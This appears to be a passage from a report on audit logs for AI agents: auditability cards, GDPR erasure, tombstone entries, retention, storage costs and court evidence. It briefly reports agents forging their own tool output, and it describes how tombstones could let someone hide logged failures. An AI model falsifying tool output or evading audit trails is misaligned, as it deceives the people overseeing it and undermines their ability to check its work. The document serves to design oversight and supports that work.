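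Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card to make such commitments comparable. It has one question for each of the five conditions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. They filled in a sample card for Aegis, a tool-call gate that some of them developed. According to the card, Aegis records only part of the chain of requests behind an action and has no built-in way to recover missing logs. A customer could learn more from these details than from a general promise of full logging.

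### Personal data and the right to erasure

An agent's log can contain anything the agent has read, including private emails and medical records. A log that records actions more faithfully is likely to hold more personal data. The AI Act does not override the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary.

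The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, which can conflict with keeping a log that nobody can change. The right does not apply to data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation, so it should not usually force a provider to erase entries that the AI Act requires it to keep. Once the required period ends, the provider needs another justification for keeping them, and keeping everything for ever would be hard to defend.

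Storing only hashes is a common answer to privacy concerns, but it loses more evidence than its supporters tend to admit. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a document is the one the agent saw, but only if someone still has the document. METR could recognise falsified tool output in July because it had the text itself, not just hashes. Hashing does not fully protect privacy either, because someone can still guess a short input and check the guess against the hash. Sharif tells companies to look for personal data "even in hashed form".

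Sharif handles erasure with a tombstone, an entry that replaces a deleted one. The tombstone keeps the original's identifier, time and hash, so the next entry still has something to link to, and it records the date and reason for the deletion. This is much better than an unmarked gap because a reader can count the missing entries.

But a tombstone can also hide tampering. Sharif's format has no field for who ordered the deletion, and the old entry's signature no longer matches the new content. In the 200-task test, a lab employee could replace 50 failures with tombstones and cite a privacy request, and the verification software would still accept the chain. This would be harder if a second person had to sign each tombstone and the erasure requests were kept for an auditor to inspect.

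A cleaner design keeps personal data out of the chain. The chain contains only a hash of each text combined with a secret random value, and the text and the value are stored separately. To honour an erasure request, the company deletes both. The chain can still be verified, and it is practically impossible to check a guess at the text against the remaining hash. The auditor can no longer read the text but can still see that an entry existed.

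### Retention, secrecy and cost

Short retention protects privacy, but logs can be deleted before anyone notices a problem. The gap in Copilot's audit log may have lasted at least a year, so a customer who kept six months of logs could have examined at most half of that period. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems to allow audits and investigations. A company could also keep full transcripts for six months and then retain only the fields its rules need, with a hold on anything connected to an open investigation.

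Nian and colleagues reply similarly to the privacy objection, suggesting that companies record selectively, according to their policies, and encrypt or redact the rest. This fits their result on undecidable rules, because each rule gives a reason to keep certain fields. However, selective recording prepares a company only for questions it has thought of. For example, nobody planning OpenAI's logs in early 2026 would have had an obvious reason to write a rule about agents forging their own tool output. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown which privacy techniques preserve enough detail for an audit.

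Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because an auditor can read logs under a duty of confidentiality without making them public. The AI Act already places such a duty on authorities that obtain a provider's logs. Controlled access works less well between competitors. A company that scores a competitor's model may reasonably refuse to show that competitor its criteria, and a neutral auditor would then have to examine both companies' records.

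Storing transcripts costs far less than reading them. A transcript of a million tokens takes up roughly 4 megabytes, so a company that produced 1,000 a day and kept them for 180 days would hold 720 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storage would cost about $14 a month. METR's AI-assisted reading in July cost roughly $300 per transcript, although many of those transcripts were longer. Even at a tenth of that price, reading all 180,000 stored transcripts would cost $5.4 million. Companies therefore have good reason to read only some of their transcripts, but cost is a poor reason not to keep text logs. Screenshots and video take up far more space and would cost more to store.

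### Logs as evidence in court

US federal courts generally admit records that a business makes routinely, unless the other side shows that the source or the method is untrustworthy. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify a digital copy in writing, typically by showing that its hash matches the original's. A matching hash proves that the copy is exact, but not that the original was accurate when the software wrote it.

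In these courts, only a person can make a hearsay statement, so the term has a narrower meaning than in Dai and colleagues' paper. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that map coordinates generated by Google Earth were not hearsay. A party can still challenge the program's accuracy, and the court can require evidence that it is reliable. For an agent's transcript, that could mean showing that the harness records every tool call, and the SWE-agent harness did not record them all.

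British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices in cases that involved data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Courts in England presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't, and defendants often could not get the technical records they needed to show this. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, had been able to change branch accounts without the branch operators' knowledge.
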